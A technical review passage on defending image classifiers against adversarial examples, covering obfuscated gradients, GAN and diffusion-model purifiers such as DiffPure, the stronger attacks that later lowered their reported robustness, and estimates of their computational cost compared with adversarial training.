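Liao and colleagues reported good results against what they called white-box attacks, but their attacker knew about the classifier and not the denoiser. Athalye and Carlini argue that resistance to such an attacker has no practical use, because any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be present. Carlini and Wagner had originally defined this unaware attacker as an extremely weak one, to show that some defences failed even against it.

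Borkar and colleagues point out that attackers often lack full knowledge of a defence, and a universal pattern that takes little effort to use may well be the only attack some systems ever face. But the MagNet result shows that an attacker needs little knowledge to succeed. A defence that depends on secrecy also fails permanently once somebody copies or steals it.

The guided denoiser has also been tested against both universal attacks and attacks on single images. Borkar and colleagues computed a universal pattern using the gradients of both the denoiser and a ResNet-152, at a budget of 10, and the system still classified 68.9% of images correctly. PGD, which changes each image separately, had reduced the accuracy of a system with the same kind of denoiser to zero with less than half that budget. Good results against universal patterns are therefore weak evidence of general robustness, for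 both feature regeneration and PRN.

### Obfuscated gradients

The guided denoiser, APE-GAN and PRN all have usable gradients, so existing attacks work on them directly. Other add-ons are harder to attack because their gradients are missing or misleading. Athalye and colleagues call these obfuscated gradients and distinguish three kinds:

- Shattered gradients come from operations that have no useful derivative. JPEG compression rounds numbers off, for example, so a tiny change to the input usually changes nothing in the output.
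- Stochastic gradients come from random choices. The gradient for one random draw may not suit the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long chains of computation, as when a cleaner runs many steps of optimisation on each image. The gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control on its way back.

All three can make a defence look robust when PGD has merely failed to find the adversarial examples.

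For shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues developed Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. A cleaner $g$ returns an image close to its input, so the attacker can treat its derivative as 1 and use

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker runs the real cleaner on the current image $\hat{x}$, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and applies that gradient to $\hat{x}$ as if the cleaner weren't there. Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. The real cleaner has to stay in the forward pass, because when Athalye and colleagues used the approximation there too, the attack became much weaker or failed completely. If the cleaner changes the image a lot, the attacker can instead compute the gradient through a differentiable function that resembles it.

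If the cleaner is random, the attacker has to average the gradient over many draws. If it runs a long optimisation loop, the attacker can sometimes avoid differentiating through the loop by searching only among images that the cleaner would leave unchanged.

Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences from a single conference in 2018. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly, under the conditions each defence's designers had set. The attacks reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 0% for JPEG compression and four other image transformations, which at their best had kept it above 60%. PixelDefend, which cleaned CIFAR-10 images with a generative model, fell from a claimed accuracy of 46% to 9%.

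The two defences without obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The PGD training of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its accuracy below what its designers had claimed. This was the strongest evidence at the time for adversarial training over add-ons, though nine papers from one conference are a small sample.

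They also listed some signs of obfuscated gradients that designers can check for themselves:

- a single-step attack works better than one with many steps;
- an attack without access to the gradients works better than one with access;
- random search finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack doesn't;
- raising the budget doesn't raise the attack's success, or even an unlimited budget doesn't bring it to 100%.

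### Defense-GAN

Defense-GAN, the defence that Athalye and colleagues only partly defeated, cleans images of handwritten digits. It uses a GAN trained on normal digits, searches for the image closest to the input that the GAN can produce, and gives the classifier that image instead. The idea is that a network that has only learned to draw normal digits can't reproduce an adversarial perturbation. Later purifiers replace the GAN with a diffusion model.

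Athalye and colleagues found that the idea behind Defense-GAN is wrong in principle. They searched the images that the GAN can produce and found some that look like one digit but that the classifier labels as another. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would return such an image unchanged, so its accuracy under this attack would be zero.

The real Defense-GAN searches by gradient descent and often misses the closest image, so it altered these examples, and many no longer fooled the classifier. Athalye and colleagues then attacked it with BPDA and succeeded on 45% of images, leaving 55% accuracy. The remaining robustness came from errors in the search, so a more exact search could have made Defense-GAN easier to break.

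## Purifying inputs with diffusion models

A diffusion model can clean an image by adding random noise and then removing it, ideally along with the attack. This avoids the search that Defense-GAN relied on. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) used this idea to build a defence called DiffPure, and most later purifiers are variations on it.

### What a diffusion model learns

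To train a diffusion model, engineers add random noise to clean images and teach a network to estimate that noise. The noise ranges from barely visible to strong enough to erase the picture. The network can separate noise from detail only by learning what the training images look like. It can then generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

A time $t$ between 0 and 1 records how much noise the image contains. At time $t$, the noisy version of an image $x$ is

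$$x(t) = \sqrt{\alpha(t)}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}\,z, \qquad \alpha(t) = e^{-\int_0^t \beta(s)\,ds}$$

where $z$ contains an independent random number for each pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with a spread of 1. The schedule $\beta$ sets how fast the noise grows. As $t$ rises, $\alpha(t)$ falls towards 0, so the picture fades and the noise takes over.

The network's output, $s_\theta(x,t)$, estimates the direction in which a small change to the noisy image would most increase its probability under the training data. DiffPure uses it as follows:

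1. Choose a stopping time $t^*$ and add the corresponding noise to the input in one go, with the formula above.
2. Call the network once and move a small step $\Delta t$ back towards $t=0$:
$$x \leftarrow x + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\left[x + 2s_\theta(x,t)\right]\Delta t + \sqrt{\beta(t)\,\Delta t}\;z$$
3. Repeat line 2 until $t$ reaches 0, drawing new random numbers $z$ each time.
4. Give the result to the classifier, whose weights stay as they were.

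With Nie and colleagues' step size of 0.001, a stopping time of 0.1 means 100 calls to the network.

A common schedule raises $\beta$ from 0.1 to 20. At $t^* = 0.1$, it multiplies the image by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32, on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1. An L-infinity attack of 8/255 changes a pixel value by at most 0.06 on that scale, so the noise is typically about five times as large as the attack.

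### Why noise should remove an attack

Random changes much larger than an attack should drown out its pattern, and a network that has only learned what clean images look like has no reason to restore it. Nie and colleagues supported this with a theorem. Let $p_t$ be the distribution of clean images after noising up to time $t$, and $q_t$ the distribution of attacked ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, can only fall as the noise grows:

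$$\frac{\partial D_{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)}{\partial t} \le 0$$

The theorem covers any attack, but it supports the defence less than it appears to. The same inequality holds if $p$ describes pictures of cats and $q$ describes pictures of dogs, because noise makes any two sets of images more alike. The defence works only if the noise removes the attack before it removes the subject of the picture.

A second theorem limits how far the purified image $\hat{x}$ can end up from the clean one. With high probability,

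$$\|\hat{x}-x\| \le \|\delta\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C_1 + \gamma\,C_2, \qquad \gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_0^{t^*}\beta(s)\,ds$$

where $\delta$ is the attack and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The last two terms grow with $t^*$, which is the damage that noise does to the image. But the attack's full size stays in the bound whatever the value of $t^*$, so the bound is smallest with no purification at all. It explains why too much noise is harmful, but the evidence that a moderate amount helps has to come from experiments.

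DiffPure needs no adversarial examples in training. Nie and colleagues downloaded diffusion models that others had trained to generate images, and put them in front of ordinary classifiers. PRN had to learn from patterns made for one classifier, whereas one diffusion model can work with any classifier of similar images. Nie and colleagues also expected DiffPure to resist unseen kinds of attack, since it had not learned to remove any particular kind.

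Choosing $t^*$ still depends on knowing something about the attack. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues used 0.075 against L2 attacks and 0.1 against L-infinity attacks. (One passage in the paper swaps these values, but its tables and explanation fit this order.) They used 0.15 on ImageNet and 0.4 or 0.5 on photographs of faces, where the attack budget was larger. Someone running a classifier has to choose one value without knowing which attack will come.

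### The trade-off in choosing the stopping time

As $t^*$ rises, clean accuracy falls steadily, while robust accuracy rises to a peak and then falls too. Nie and colleagues gave results at two stopping times for three tasks. The face tasks are to tell whether a person is wearing glasses or smiling. The robust accuracies are for BPDA with gradients averaged over random draws, at L-infinity budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 16/255 for faces:

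| Task | $t^*$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.075 | 91.0% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 89.0% | 81.4% |
| Faces, glasses | 0.4 | 93.9% | 89.5% |
| Faces, glasses | 0.5 | 93.8% | 90.6% |
| Faces, smiling | 0.4 | 89.8% | 55.7% |
| Faces, smiling | 0.5 | 87.6% | 59.1% |

The extra noise hardly affects the recognition of glasses, but it lowers clean accuracy by about two points for smiles, which depend on finer detail. The robust accuracies are probably too high, because BPDA only approximates the purifier's gradient and later white-box attacks were much more successful. The results still suggest that diffusion models clean better than GANs, since the best GAN-based cleaner in the comparison kept 75.0% accuracy under the same attack on the glasses task.

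The CIFAR-10 classifier was a WideResNet-28-10, which reaches 96.0% with ordinary training in Bunzel's comparison. Purification therefore lowers clean accuracy by roughly five points at $t^* = 0.075$ and seven at 0.1. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks lose 7.6 points on average at the L-infinity budget, so DiffPure has little or no advantage in clean accuracy on this dataset. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 behind DiffPure reached 67.8% clean accuracy, compared with 64.0% for the most robust adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Nie and colleagues tested.

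The randomness added during denoising also contributes to robustness. When Nie and colleagues replaced the random steps with an equivalent deterministic process using the same diffusion model, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 89.0% to 90.8%, but robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. Faster purifiers may also lose robustness, because many of the usual methods for speeding up diffusion models are deterministic.

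### A hundred network calls for every image

DiffPure has to purify every image, whether or not anyone has attacked it. Nie and colleagues timed single images on a V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017:

| Dataset | No purifier | $t^* = 0.05$ | $t^* = 0.1$ | $t^* = 0.15$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network calls | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.055 s | 5.12 s | 10.56 s | 15.36 s |
| ImageNet | 0.062 s | 5.58 s | 11.13 s | 17.14 s |

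Purification time grows in proportion to the number of calls to the diffusion model, each of which takes about a tenth of a second. At $t^* = 0.1$, processing a CIFAR-10 image takes about 190 times as long as without the purifier. Nie and colleagues acknowledged that this rules out real-time use.

These times don't closely reflect the amount of computation. The ImageNet purifier works on images with 64 times as many pixels and uses a different network, yet it takes only about a tenth longer. A GPU that handles one small image at a time probably spends most of its time starting operations rather than doing arithmetic. The number of operations would matter more on a busy server, which would process many images together.

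### Faster purifiers and what they give up

*Purify++* (2023) was an early attempt to reduce the computation. It used a better diffusion model, a more efficient method of removing the noise step by step, and tighter control of the randomness. Later designs have cut the number of steps much further.

Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, use a newer type of diffusion model that can take longer steps. They compared ImageNet times on an H100, a much faster GPU than the V100. The comparison includes a purifier by Lee and Kim that adds and removes noise in eight successive rounds:

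| Purifier | Steps | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| NADD | 29 | 1.08 |
| DiffPure | 100 | 4.13 |
| Lee and Kim, one round | 200 | 15.88 |
| Lee and Kim, eight rounds | 620 | 46.98 |

NADD's claimed 47-fold speed-up is relative to the eight-round purifier, though the times in the table imply a 43.5-fold speed-up. NADD is 3.8 times as fast as DiffPure. That figure is somewhat uncertain, because an appendix lists 1.2 seconds for a time step of 10 and 2.5 seconds for 20, which is hard to reconcile with 1.08 seconds for 29 steps.

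NADD also starts from much more noise than DiffPure, which would normally destroy the picture. To prevent this, it mixes the result $\hat{x}$ of each denoising step with the original input:

$$\hat{x} \leftarrow (1-w)\,\hat{x} + w\,(x+u)$$

Here $x$ is the input, which may contain an attack, and $u$ is a random offset whose length lies between two fixed limits. The offset is meant to keep the result close to the input but not identical to it. The mixing stops once the noise falls below a cutoff. Without the cutoff, robust accuracy dropped almost to zero, because the purifier put the attack back.

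With the paper's formula and settings, the weight $w$ stays above about 0.85 until the cutoff, so each step's result is mostly the input plus its offset, with only a small part from the denoiser. This may explain why raising the starting noise 64-fold hardly changed clean accuracy in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. It also suggests that much of the added noise has little effect on the final image.

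NADD depends more on the type of attack than DiffPure was meant to. On CIFAR-10, Nguyen and colleagues used a higher cutoff for L-infinity attacks than for L2 attacks. Clean accuracy with a WideResNet-28-10 was 90.2% with the L-infinity settings and 93.3% with the L2 settings, but an operator can use only one group of settings at a time. On ImageNet, NADD's clean accuracy was 76.2%, compared with 71.5% for DiffPure in the same table.

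Consistency models go further and can remove all the noise in one call. Such a model learns a function $f$ that returns the same clean image from every point on a denoising path:

$$f(x_t, t) = f(x_{t'}, t') \quad \text{for all } t, t'$$

Engineers usually obtain a one-step purifier by distillation, training a new network to reproduce in one step what an existing diffusion model does in many. In *DBLP*, Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025) distilled one that works on a compressed version of the image. They report about 0.2 seconds per image and a clean accuracy of 94.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.4% for the undefended classifier and 92.5% for DiffPure.

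DBLP gives up attack-free training. At each training step, Huang and colleagues compute a perturbation that fools a classifier, add it to the compressed image, and train the purifier to return the clean version. The purifier may therefore overfit to that attack and classifier, as PRN did. Denoising in a few large steps also loses detail, so DBLP guides the purifier with a map of the edges in the input. An attacker who knows this could try to alter those edges. A purifier that runs only once also has fewer chances to add randomness, which was important for DiffPure's robustness.

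Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, blur each image with a simple filter and then restore it with a diffusion model made to sharpen low-resolution images. The model takes 15 steps, and they report an average 44-fold speed-up over earlier diffusion defences. The blurring removes fine detail by design, so the diffusion model has to generate plausible replacements. The robustness results are hard to rely on because the adaptive attacks followed gradients through the diffusion model but not through the blurring.

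### Obtaining a suitable diffusion model

DiffPure needed no training because suitable models were already available for all three of its datasets. Training one from scratch takes a lot of computation. Nguyen and colleagues trained their ImageNet model on 64 H100 GPUs for 917,000 iterations of 2,048 images each, which is 1.9 billion training examples, or nearly 1,500 passes through ImageNet. Distillation needs less training but still requires an existing model to copy.

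A purifier moves images towards those it saw in training, so it could damage pictures of an unfamiliar kind. A model trained on everyday photographs, for example, might smooth away an unusual feature in a medical scan. In a mild test of this, Dai and colleagues applied a purifier trained on ImageNet to CIFAR-10 and got 92.5% clean accuracy with a WideResNet-28-10. Further training on CIFAR-10 raised this to 94.3%, although each figure has an uncertainty of about 1.5 points. The extra training also used adversarial examples made against a ResNet-50.

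Both datasets contain photographs of subjects such as animals and vehicles, so results on them are weak evidence about scans or satellite images. Nie and colleagues also found that diffusion models are sensitive to colour, and they do not expect DiffPure to defend against colour changes.

### When does an add-on need more computation?

An add-on has used as much extra computation as adversarial training after

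$$N = \frac{\text{extra operations for adversarial training} - \text{operations to train the add-on}}{\text{extra operations per query}}$$

queries, and beyond that number the add-on has used more. The estimates below are for ImageNet and rest on these assumptions:

- Training makes 90 passes through 1.28 million images, or 115 million images in total.
- Adversarial training uses a ten-step attack and takes 27 forward passes per image instead of 3, so 24 are extra.
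- A forward pass takes 1.5 billion multiply-adds for GoogLeNet and 4 billion for ResNet-50.
- PRN takes 19.1 billion multiply-adds per image.
- One call to DiffPure's ImageNet model takes about 1,100 billion, a typical figure for a diffusion model of that size.
- The diffusion model is free to download, and the robust classifier is no larger than the ordinary one.

For GoogLeNet, adversarial training adds 115 million × 24 × 1.5 billion, or about $4.1\times10^{18}$ multiply-adds. Training PRN takes $6\times10^{16}$, not counting the work of computing the universal patterns. It uses a million examples, each needing the equivalent of three passes through PRN and two through GoogLeNet. Dividing the difference between the two totals by 19.1 billion gives about 214 million queries.

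For ResNet-50, adversarial training adds about $1.1\times10^{19}$ multiply-adds. DiffPure with $t^* = 0.15$ calls the diffusion model 150 times per image, using $1.65\times10^{14}$ multiply-adds, so it matches this added compute after about 67,000 queries. A service handling ten images a second would reach that number in under two hours, but would take about eight months to reach PRN's break-even point of 214 million queries.

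Changing the assumptions moves the results a lot:

| Add-on | Ten-step adversarial training | Single-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| PRN | 214 million | 24 million |
| Diffusion purifier, 150 calls | 67,000 | 8,400 |
| Diffusion purifier, 29 calls | 350,000 | 43,000 |
| Diffusion purifier, 1 call | 10 million | 1.3 million |

The second column assumes that single-step training takes twice as much computation as ordinary training. The lower rows assume that every purifier uses a network as large as DiffPure's, so a purifier with a smaller network would break even later. These rows also leave out the computation for distillation.

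In Nie and colleagues' timings, purification at $t^* = 0.15$ took about 275 times as long as classification. That ratio would put DiffPure's break-even point at 10 million queries, very different from the estimate based on operation counts. But the classifier's 0.062 seconds is probably mostly overhead, which large training batches avoid, so the operation count is the better basis for the estimate.

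An operator who has to train the diffusion model saves no computation over adversarial training when defending only one classifier. NADD's 1.9 billion training examples would take as much computation as 5.6 billion forward passes, at three per example. This would be twice the 2.8 billion extra passes for adversarial training, even if each pass took no more computation than one through ResNet-50, which is unlikely. However, Bartoldson and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 classifier also required computation that is easy to overlook, because someone had to train the generators of its synthetic images.

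Another reason PRN's figure is generous is that PRN uses more computation than universal adversarial training almost from the first query, though both offer the same kind of protection.

Add-ons compare better when an operator has many classifiers or replaces them often, because each new classifier needs its own adversarial training, while one diffusion model can serve all of them. With ten ResNet-50 classifiers behind the same downloaded purifier, DiffPure would break even after 670,000 queries in total, which is still less than a day's traffic at ten images a second.

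## How diffusion purifiers fared under stronger tests

Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure kept 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and a WideResNet-28-10 behind the purifier. Two attacks published in 2023 lowered this to about 47%, and another in May 2026 lowered it to 42.75%. The defence stayed the same, but attackers found better ways to compute gradients through the purifier and evaluators changed how they dealt with its randomness.

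### Why DiffPure was hard to attack

DiffPure has two of the features that obscure gradients in other add-ons, a long chain of computation and random noise. Kang, Song and Li (2023) point out in *DiffAttack* that memory is also an obstacle, because ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of thousands of layers, more than a GPU can hold.

Nie and colleagues had dealt with the memory problem with the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a continuous process and finds the gradient by solving a second equation backwards in time, without storing the intermediate results. The gradient is exact in theory, but a computer has to solve the equation in finite steps, and the resulting errors can add up and weaken the attack.

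### Two better attacks in 2023

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed gradients through a shorter denoising process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. This let them use ordinary backpropagation, which could handle only 20 steps even with 40 GB of memory. They then tested the resulting images on the full purifier.

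The attack was PGD with 200 steps, averaging the gradient over 20 random purifications at each step. On 512 images, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.4% when PGD used adjoint gradients and 46.8% when it used gradients from the shorter purification process. Robust accuracy was 63.6% under AutoAttack, the field's standard test, which was therefore much weaker here than PGD with the shorter-process gradients.

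Another purifier, GDMP, did worse. Its robust accuracy fell from 75.6% under BPDA to 24.1% under the stronger test. GDMP steers each denoising step to keep the result similar to the input, and this steering was part of the problem, apparently because keeping more of the input's detail also kept more of the attack. Robust accuracy was 38.4% without steering and only 6.9% with the version that gave the best clean accuracy.

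Kang and colleagues saved memory by storing only the image at each denoising step and recomputing the rest when needed. To help with vanishing gradients, they gave the attacker a second goal besides a wrong label:

$$\max\; L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_t\left[\alpha(t)\, d(x_t, x'_t)\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the image at time $t$ while the purifier adds noise, $x'_t$ is the image at the same time while it removes noise, and $d$ is the distance between them. The weights $\lambda$ and $\alpha(t)$ set how much each part counts. The second term disrupts the purifier at many points in the process, so the attacker doesn't rely entirely on a gradient from the classifier at the end. This attack left DiffPure with 46.88% robust accuracy, or 45.31% with a larger classifier.

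### Exact gradients and fifty purifications

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, computed exact gradients through all 100 denoising steps with a technique called gradient checkpointing:

1. Run the purifier forwards, saving only the image and the random noise at each step.
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss at the purified image.
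3. Rerun the last denoising step from its saved image and noise, and pass the gradient back through that step alone.
4. Free the memory and do the same for the step before, until the gradient reaches the input.

Memory use hardly grows with the number of steps, though each step has to run twice. Kang and colleagues had used much the same idea, but Du and colleagues compared the code and report that the earlier attack on DiffPure still relied on the adjoint method.

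They also tried to reduce the effect of chance on the score. When they ran the attack three times on the same 60 images and purified each attacked image once, robust accuracy was 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3%. Averaging the classifier's scores over 50 purifications narrowed the range to 55.0–58.3%. Averaging gives borderline images whichever outcome is more common, so it raises robust accuracy when an attack usually fails and lowers it when the attack usually succeeds.

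Du and colleagues then re-scored the earlier attacks in the same way:

| Gradients used in the attack | Robust accuracy as first reported | Re-scored with 50 purifications |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA, treating the purifier's derivative as 1 | 81.4% | 86.1% |
| Adjoint method | 70.6% | 91.7% |
| DiffAttack | 46.9% | 61.6% |
| Shorter denoising process | 46.8% | 50.6% |
| Exact | 42.8% | 42.8% |

The published figures of 70.64%, 46.88% and 42.75% were therefore not all scored the same way. The drop from DiffAttack to exact gradients looks like about four points, but it is 19 points after re-scoring. Du and colleagues argue that an evaluator who stops as soon as one random purification fails will count attacks that succeed once by luck but not when repeated.

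However, the re-scored figures for rival attacks may be too high. The adjoint attack had almost no effect in this test, which used only 100 images. Even with a single purification, accuracy under the attack was 88.3%, while Lee and Kim had measured 74.4% with a similar attack. The result for exact gradients is more reliable, because a weak implementation of the attack could only make the defence look better. Plain PGD with exact gradients gave a similar figure of 41.8%.

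The same technique did even more damage to a purifier built on an energy-based model, which scores how natural an image looks. This purifier changes the image in 1,500 small steps to improve its score. Its robust accuracy was 49.8% under BPDA and 6.1% under exact gradients.

### Attacking the purifier itself

The usual case for diffusion purification is that it moves any input back towards natural images. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, quote a formula that expresses this:

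$$\Pr(\hat{x}\mid x) \;\propto\; p(\hat{x})\,\exp\left(-\frac{\alpha(t^*)\,\|\hat{x}-x\|_2^2}{2(1-\alpha(t^*))}\right)$$

The purified image $\hat{x}$ should be close to the input $x$ and likely among natural images, meaning that $p(\hat{x})$ is large. Adversarial patterns are rare in natural images, so the purifier should almost never return an image that contains one.

But the formula assumes that the network estimates the direction towards natural images correctly at every step. Kassis and colleagues point out that this network makes errors, as any neural network does. An attacker who passes the classifier's gradient back through the purifier can use PGD to search for inputs on which those errors build up, so that the purifier itself helps to create an adversarial example that the classifier gets wrong.

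They present this as a theorem in which the attack optimises the purifier's weights as if they depended on the input. The actual weights stay fixed, so the theorem is mainly another way of describing how the gradient passes through the purifier. Their claim that the attack targets the purifier rather than the classifier is overstated, because the chain rule still includes the classifier's gradient. The argument shows why modelling natural images well does not guarantee robustness, but experiments are needed to measure how often an attack succeeds.

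For those experiments, Kassis and colleagues corrected several faults in earlier code:

- Attacks averaged over too few purifications because they ran them one at a time. The new code runs up to 128 in parallel.
- Rounding made the backward pass call the network at slightly different times from the forward pass.
- For purifiers that steer the denoising with the original input, the code ignored the gradient that flows through the steering.

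The last fault mattered most for MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the input only for steering, so the attacker has no meaningful gradient without the path through the steering. MimicDiffusion had reported 92.67% robust accuracy with a WideResNet-28-10. With the path restored, a majority vote over 128 purifications gave the right label for only 25.78% of attacked images.

When the attack used corrected gradients and each final image was purified once, DiffPure kept 48.05% accuracy after only ten attack steps, compared with 62.11% in an earlier evaluation. The 48.05% figure is close to the other results above. *DiffBreak* reports much lower figures because it counts differently.

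### Ten tries at the same image

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argued that testing one purification per image underestimates the risk from an attacker who submits the same image again. Each submission gets new random noise, so a failed attack may work next time. If each try has a probability $p$ of fooling the system, the probability of at least one success in $n$ independent tries is

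$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For $p = 0.1$ and ten tries, this is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%. After twenty tries it is 88%.

This calculation applies to one image, so the average success rate over a test set can't replace $p$. Suppose an attack succeeds on 10% of single tries because it always works on a tenth of the images and never works on the rest. Ten tries would then still break only 10% of the images.

The worst-case measure in *DiffHammer* counts an image as robust only if every one of ten purifications leads to the right label. Kassis and colleagues applied it to DiffPure with a WideResNet-70-16 and 256 CIFAR-10 images, and also recorded the result of a majority vote among the ten:

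| Attack | Worst case, earlier gradients | Worst case, corrected gradients | Majority vote, corrected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | 36.91% | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| DiffAttack | 33.79% | 15.63% | 39.45% |
| DiffHammer | 22.66% | 10.16% | 38.28% |

Correcting the gradients roughly halved worst-case accuracy under all three attacks, although the earlier result for the standard attack used PGD and the corrected ones used AutoAttack. It also made special attacks mostly unnecessary. DiffAttack's extra loss did not change majority-vote accuracy here and weakened the attack in an ImageNet test. DiffHammer, which concentrates on the random purifications that are easiest to fool, succeeded on only three more images out of 256.

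### Is the worst-case measure fair?

The measure best suits systems that allow repeated attempts. *DiffHammer* gives the example of a login system that might block someone after ten failures. Kassis and colleagues add filters for spam, phishing and child sexual abuse material, where a sender can often retry without limit and needs only one message to get through. For a photograph that can be submitted only once, the relevant figure is the average chance of failure on a single try.

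An adversarially trained network gives the same answer every time, so an attacker gains nothing by submitting the same image ten times. Its ordinary robust accuracy doesn't reflect this advantage. The attacker can still try ten different altered versions of the original image, but AutoAttack already allows for this by counting an image as broken if any of its four attacks works.

The experiments apply the measure in a way that is harder to defend. They check ten purifications after every attack step, for up to 100 steps, and stop at the first failure, so the attack gets up to 1,000 random draws. If an image had a 1% chance of failure per draw and the attack never improved on it, the evaluation would almost certainly record a successful attack. An attacker who then submitted that image ten times would have just under a 10% chance of fooling the real system. The worst-case figures could therefore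 be too low even for systems that allow ten tries. It would be better to save the final image and test it on ten new purifications.

Kassis and colleagues ran one similar test, which purified the final image 20 times and counted the attack as successful if any purification failed. DiffPure kept 30.86% accuracy with a WideResNet-28-10. That is well above 17.19%, even though the test purified each image twice as many times, but the classifier and the number of attack steps also differed.

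A purifier can also fail on unaltered images. If its random noise causes the wrong label 5% of the time for a particular clean image, the chance of at least one error in ten tries is 40%. Some of the low worst-case accuracy may therefore come from the purifier's ordinary mistakes, so evaluators should also report worst-case accuracy on clean images.

### Majority voting

Kassis and colleagues suggest purifying each image several times and returning the most common label. When an attack succeeds on 10% of purifications, the chance that it succeeds on six or more out of ten is only about 0.015%. Voting makes matters worse when the attack usually succeeds. If it succeeds on 70% of purifications, the vote is wrong 85% of the time, provided the wrong answers agree.

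Voting raised DiffPure's robust accuracy to about 39%, from a worst case of 10% to 17%. This is close to the 42.75% that Du and colleagues got by averaging 50 purifications, even though the two groups used different code, images and classifiers. About 40% therefore seems a reasonable estimate of DiffPure's robustness on CIFAR-10 at this budget, against an attacker who has to fool it reliably. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy with voting among eight purifications was 30% to 33%, depending on the classifier.

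Voting also improves clean accuracy, which rose from 89.0% to 93.3% when Du and colleagues averaged 50 purifications. But every vote needs another full purification. In the earlier estimate for a ResNet-50, DiffPure used as much extra computation as adversarial training after about 67,000 queries. With eight votes per image, it would reach that point after about 8,400 queries, or 14 minutes of traffic at ten images a second.

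### Smooth changes instead of pixel noise

Most attacks change neighbouring pixels in unrelated ways, which resembles the noise that a diffusion model removes. Kassis and colleagues designed a low-frequency attack, which makes smooth changes across groups of pixels. It passes the image through a chain of filters, each of which replaces a pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The attacker can choose different weights for every pixel. With $F_w$ for the filters and $\delta$ for a direct change to the image, the attacker minimises

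$$\ell\left(F_w(x+\delta),y\right) + c\,\max\left\{d\left(x,F_w(x+\delta)\right)-0.05,\;0\right\}$$

where $\ell$ falls as the purified image becomes more likely to get a wrong label. The distance $d$ is LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look to a person. The second term is zero while the distance stays below 0.05, so the attacker pays nothing for changes that should be hard to see.

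This attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 3%, even with a majority vote among 128 purifications. On ImageNet, with a majority vote among eight, accuracy was zero for all three classifiers tested.

The attack doesn't keep to the 8/255 budget, so these results aren't comparable with the series that began at 70.64%. They don't favour adversarial training either, since the same attack reduced an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 to 0.78% accuracy. The claim that people won't notice the changes depends on a threshold from earlier work on image watermarks.

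### Two replies from 2026

Newer purifiers claim to withstand these attacks. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, adjust the image a little at a time instead of running the denoising process once. At each step, their method adds two different amounts of noise to the image and denoises both versions. The version with more noise, $u_c$, loses more of the attack but also more detail, while the other, $u_f$, keeps more of both. The method then moves the image towards

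$$u_c + \gamma\,(u_f - u_c)$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the target is just $u_f$. Robustness to L-infinity attacks was best at $\gamma = 1.5$, a value that exaggerates the difference between the two versions.

*PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) removes the randomness. It adds noise to an image, uses a diffusion model to estimate that noise, and measures the error. The error tends to be lower for natural images, so the method searches near the input for an image with a low error, preferring images where small changes don't raise the error much. The noise comes from a fixed seed, which the attacker is assumed to know. Because the seed is fixed, resubmitting an image doesn't help the attacker, and there are no random draws to average over.

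The table gives their main results on CIFAR-10. All are for L-infinity attacks at 8/255 except the low-frequency one:

| Defence | Attack and gradients | Images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TARO, two noise levels | AutoAttack, through the whole purifier | 128 | 71.1% |
| TARO with a model of attacks | AutoAttack, through the whole purifier | 128 | 87.5% |
| TARO with a model of attacks | Low-frequency attack | 64 | 90.1% |
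| PurSAMERE | BPDA, 20 steps | 10,000 | 69.1% |
| PurSAMERE | BPDA, 200 steps | 1,000 | 67.9% |

TARO's headline result is higher still, at 88.6% for a version with three noise levels, but that test used PGD with a gradient that covers only one step of the purifier. The version with two levels scored 88.3% under the same attack and 71.1% when the attacker used the gradient of the whole process. Even 71.1% may be too high, because that test used AutoAttack, which Lee and Kim found much weaker than PGD against purifiers.

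The version that kept 87.5% includes a model of adversarial perturbations trained on examples from particular attacks, so, like DBLP, it needs attacks for training. Surprisingly, the low-frequency attack that defeated both DiffPure and an adversarially trained network had almost no effect on it. That could mean that TARO works, or that the attack isn't getting a usable gradient through TARO's optimisation loop. Wesego and Rooshenas checked whether one shortcut in the loop was hiding the gradient, and robustness fell by less than two points when they removed it. An attack by another group would be better evidence.

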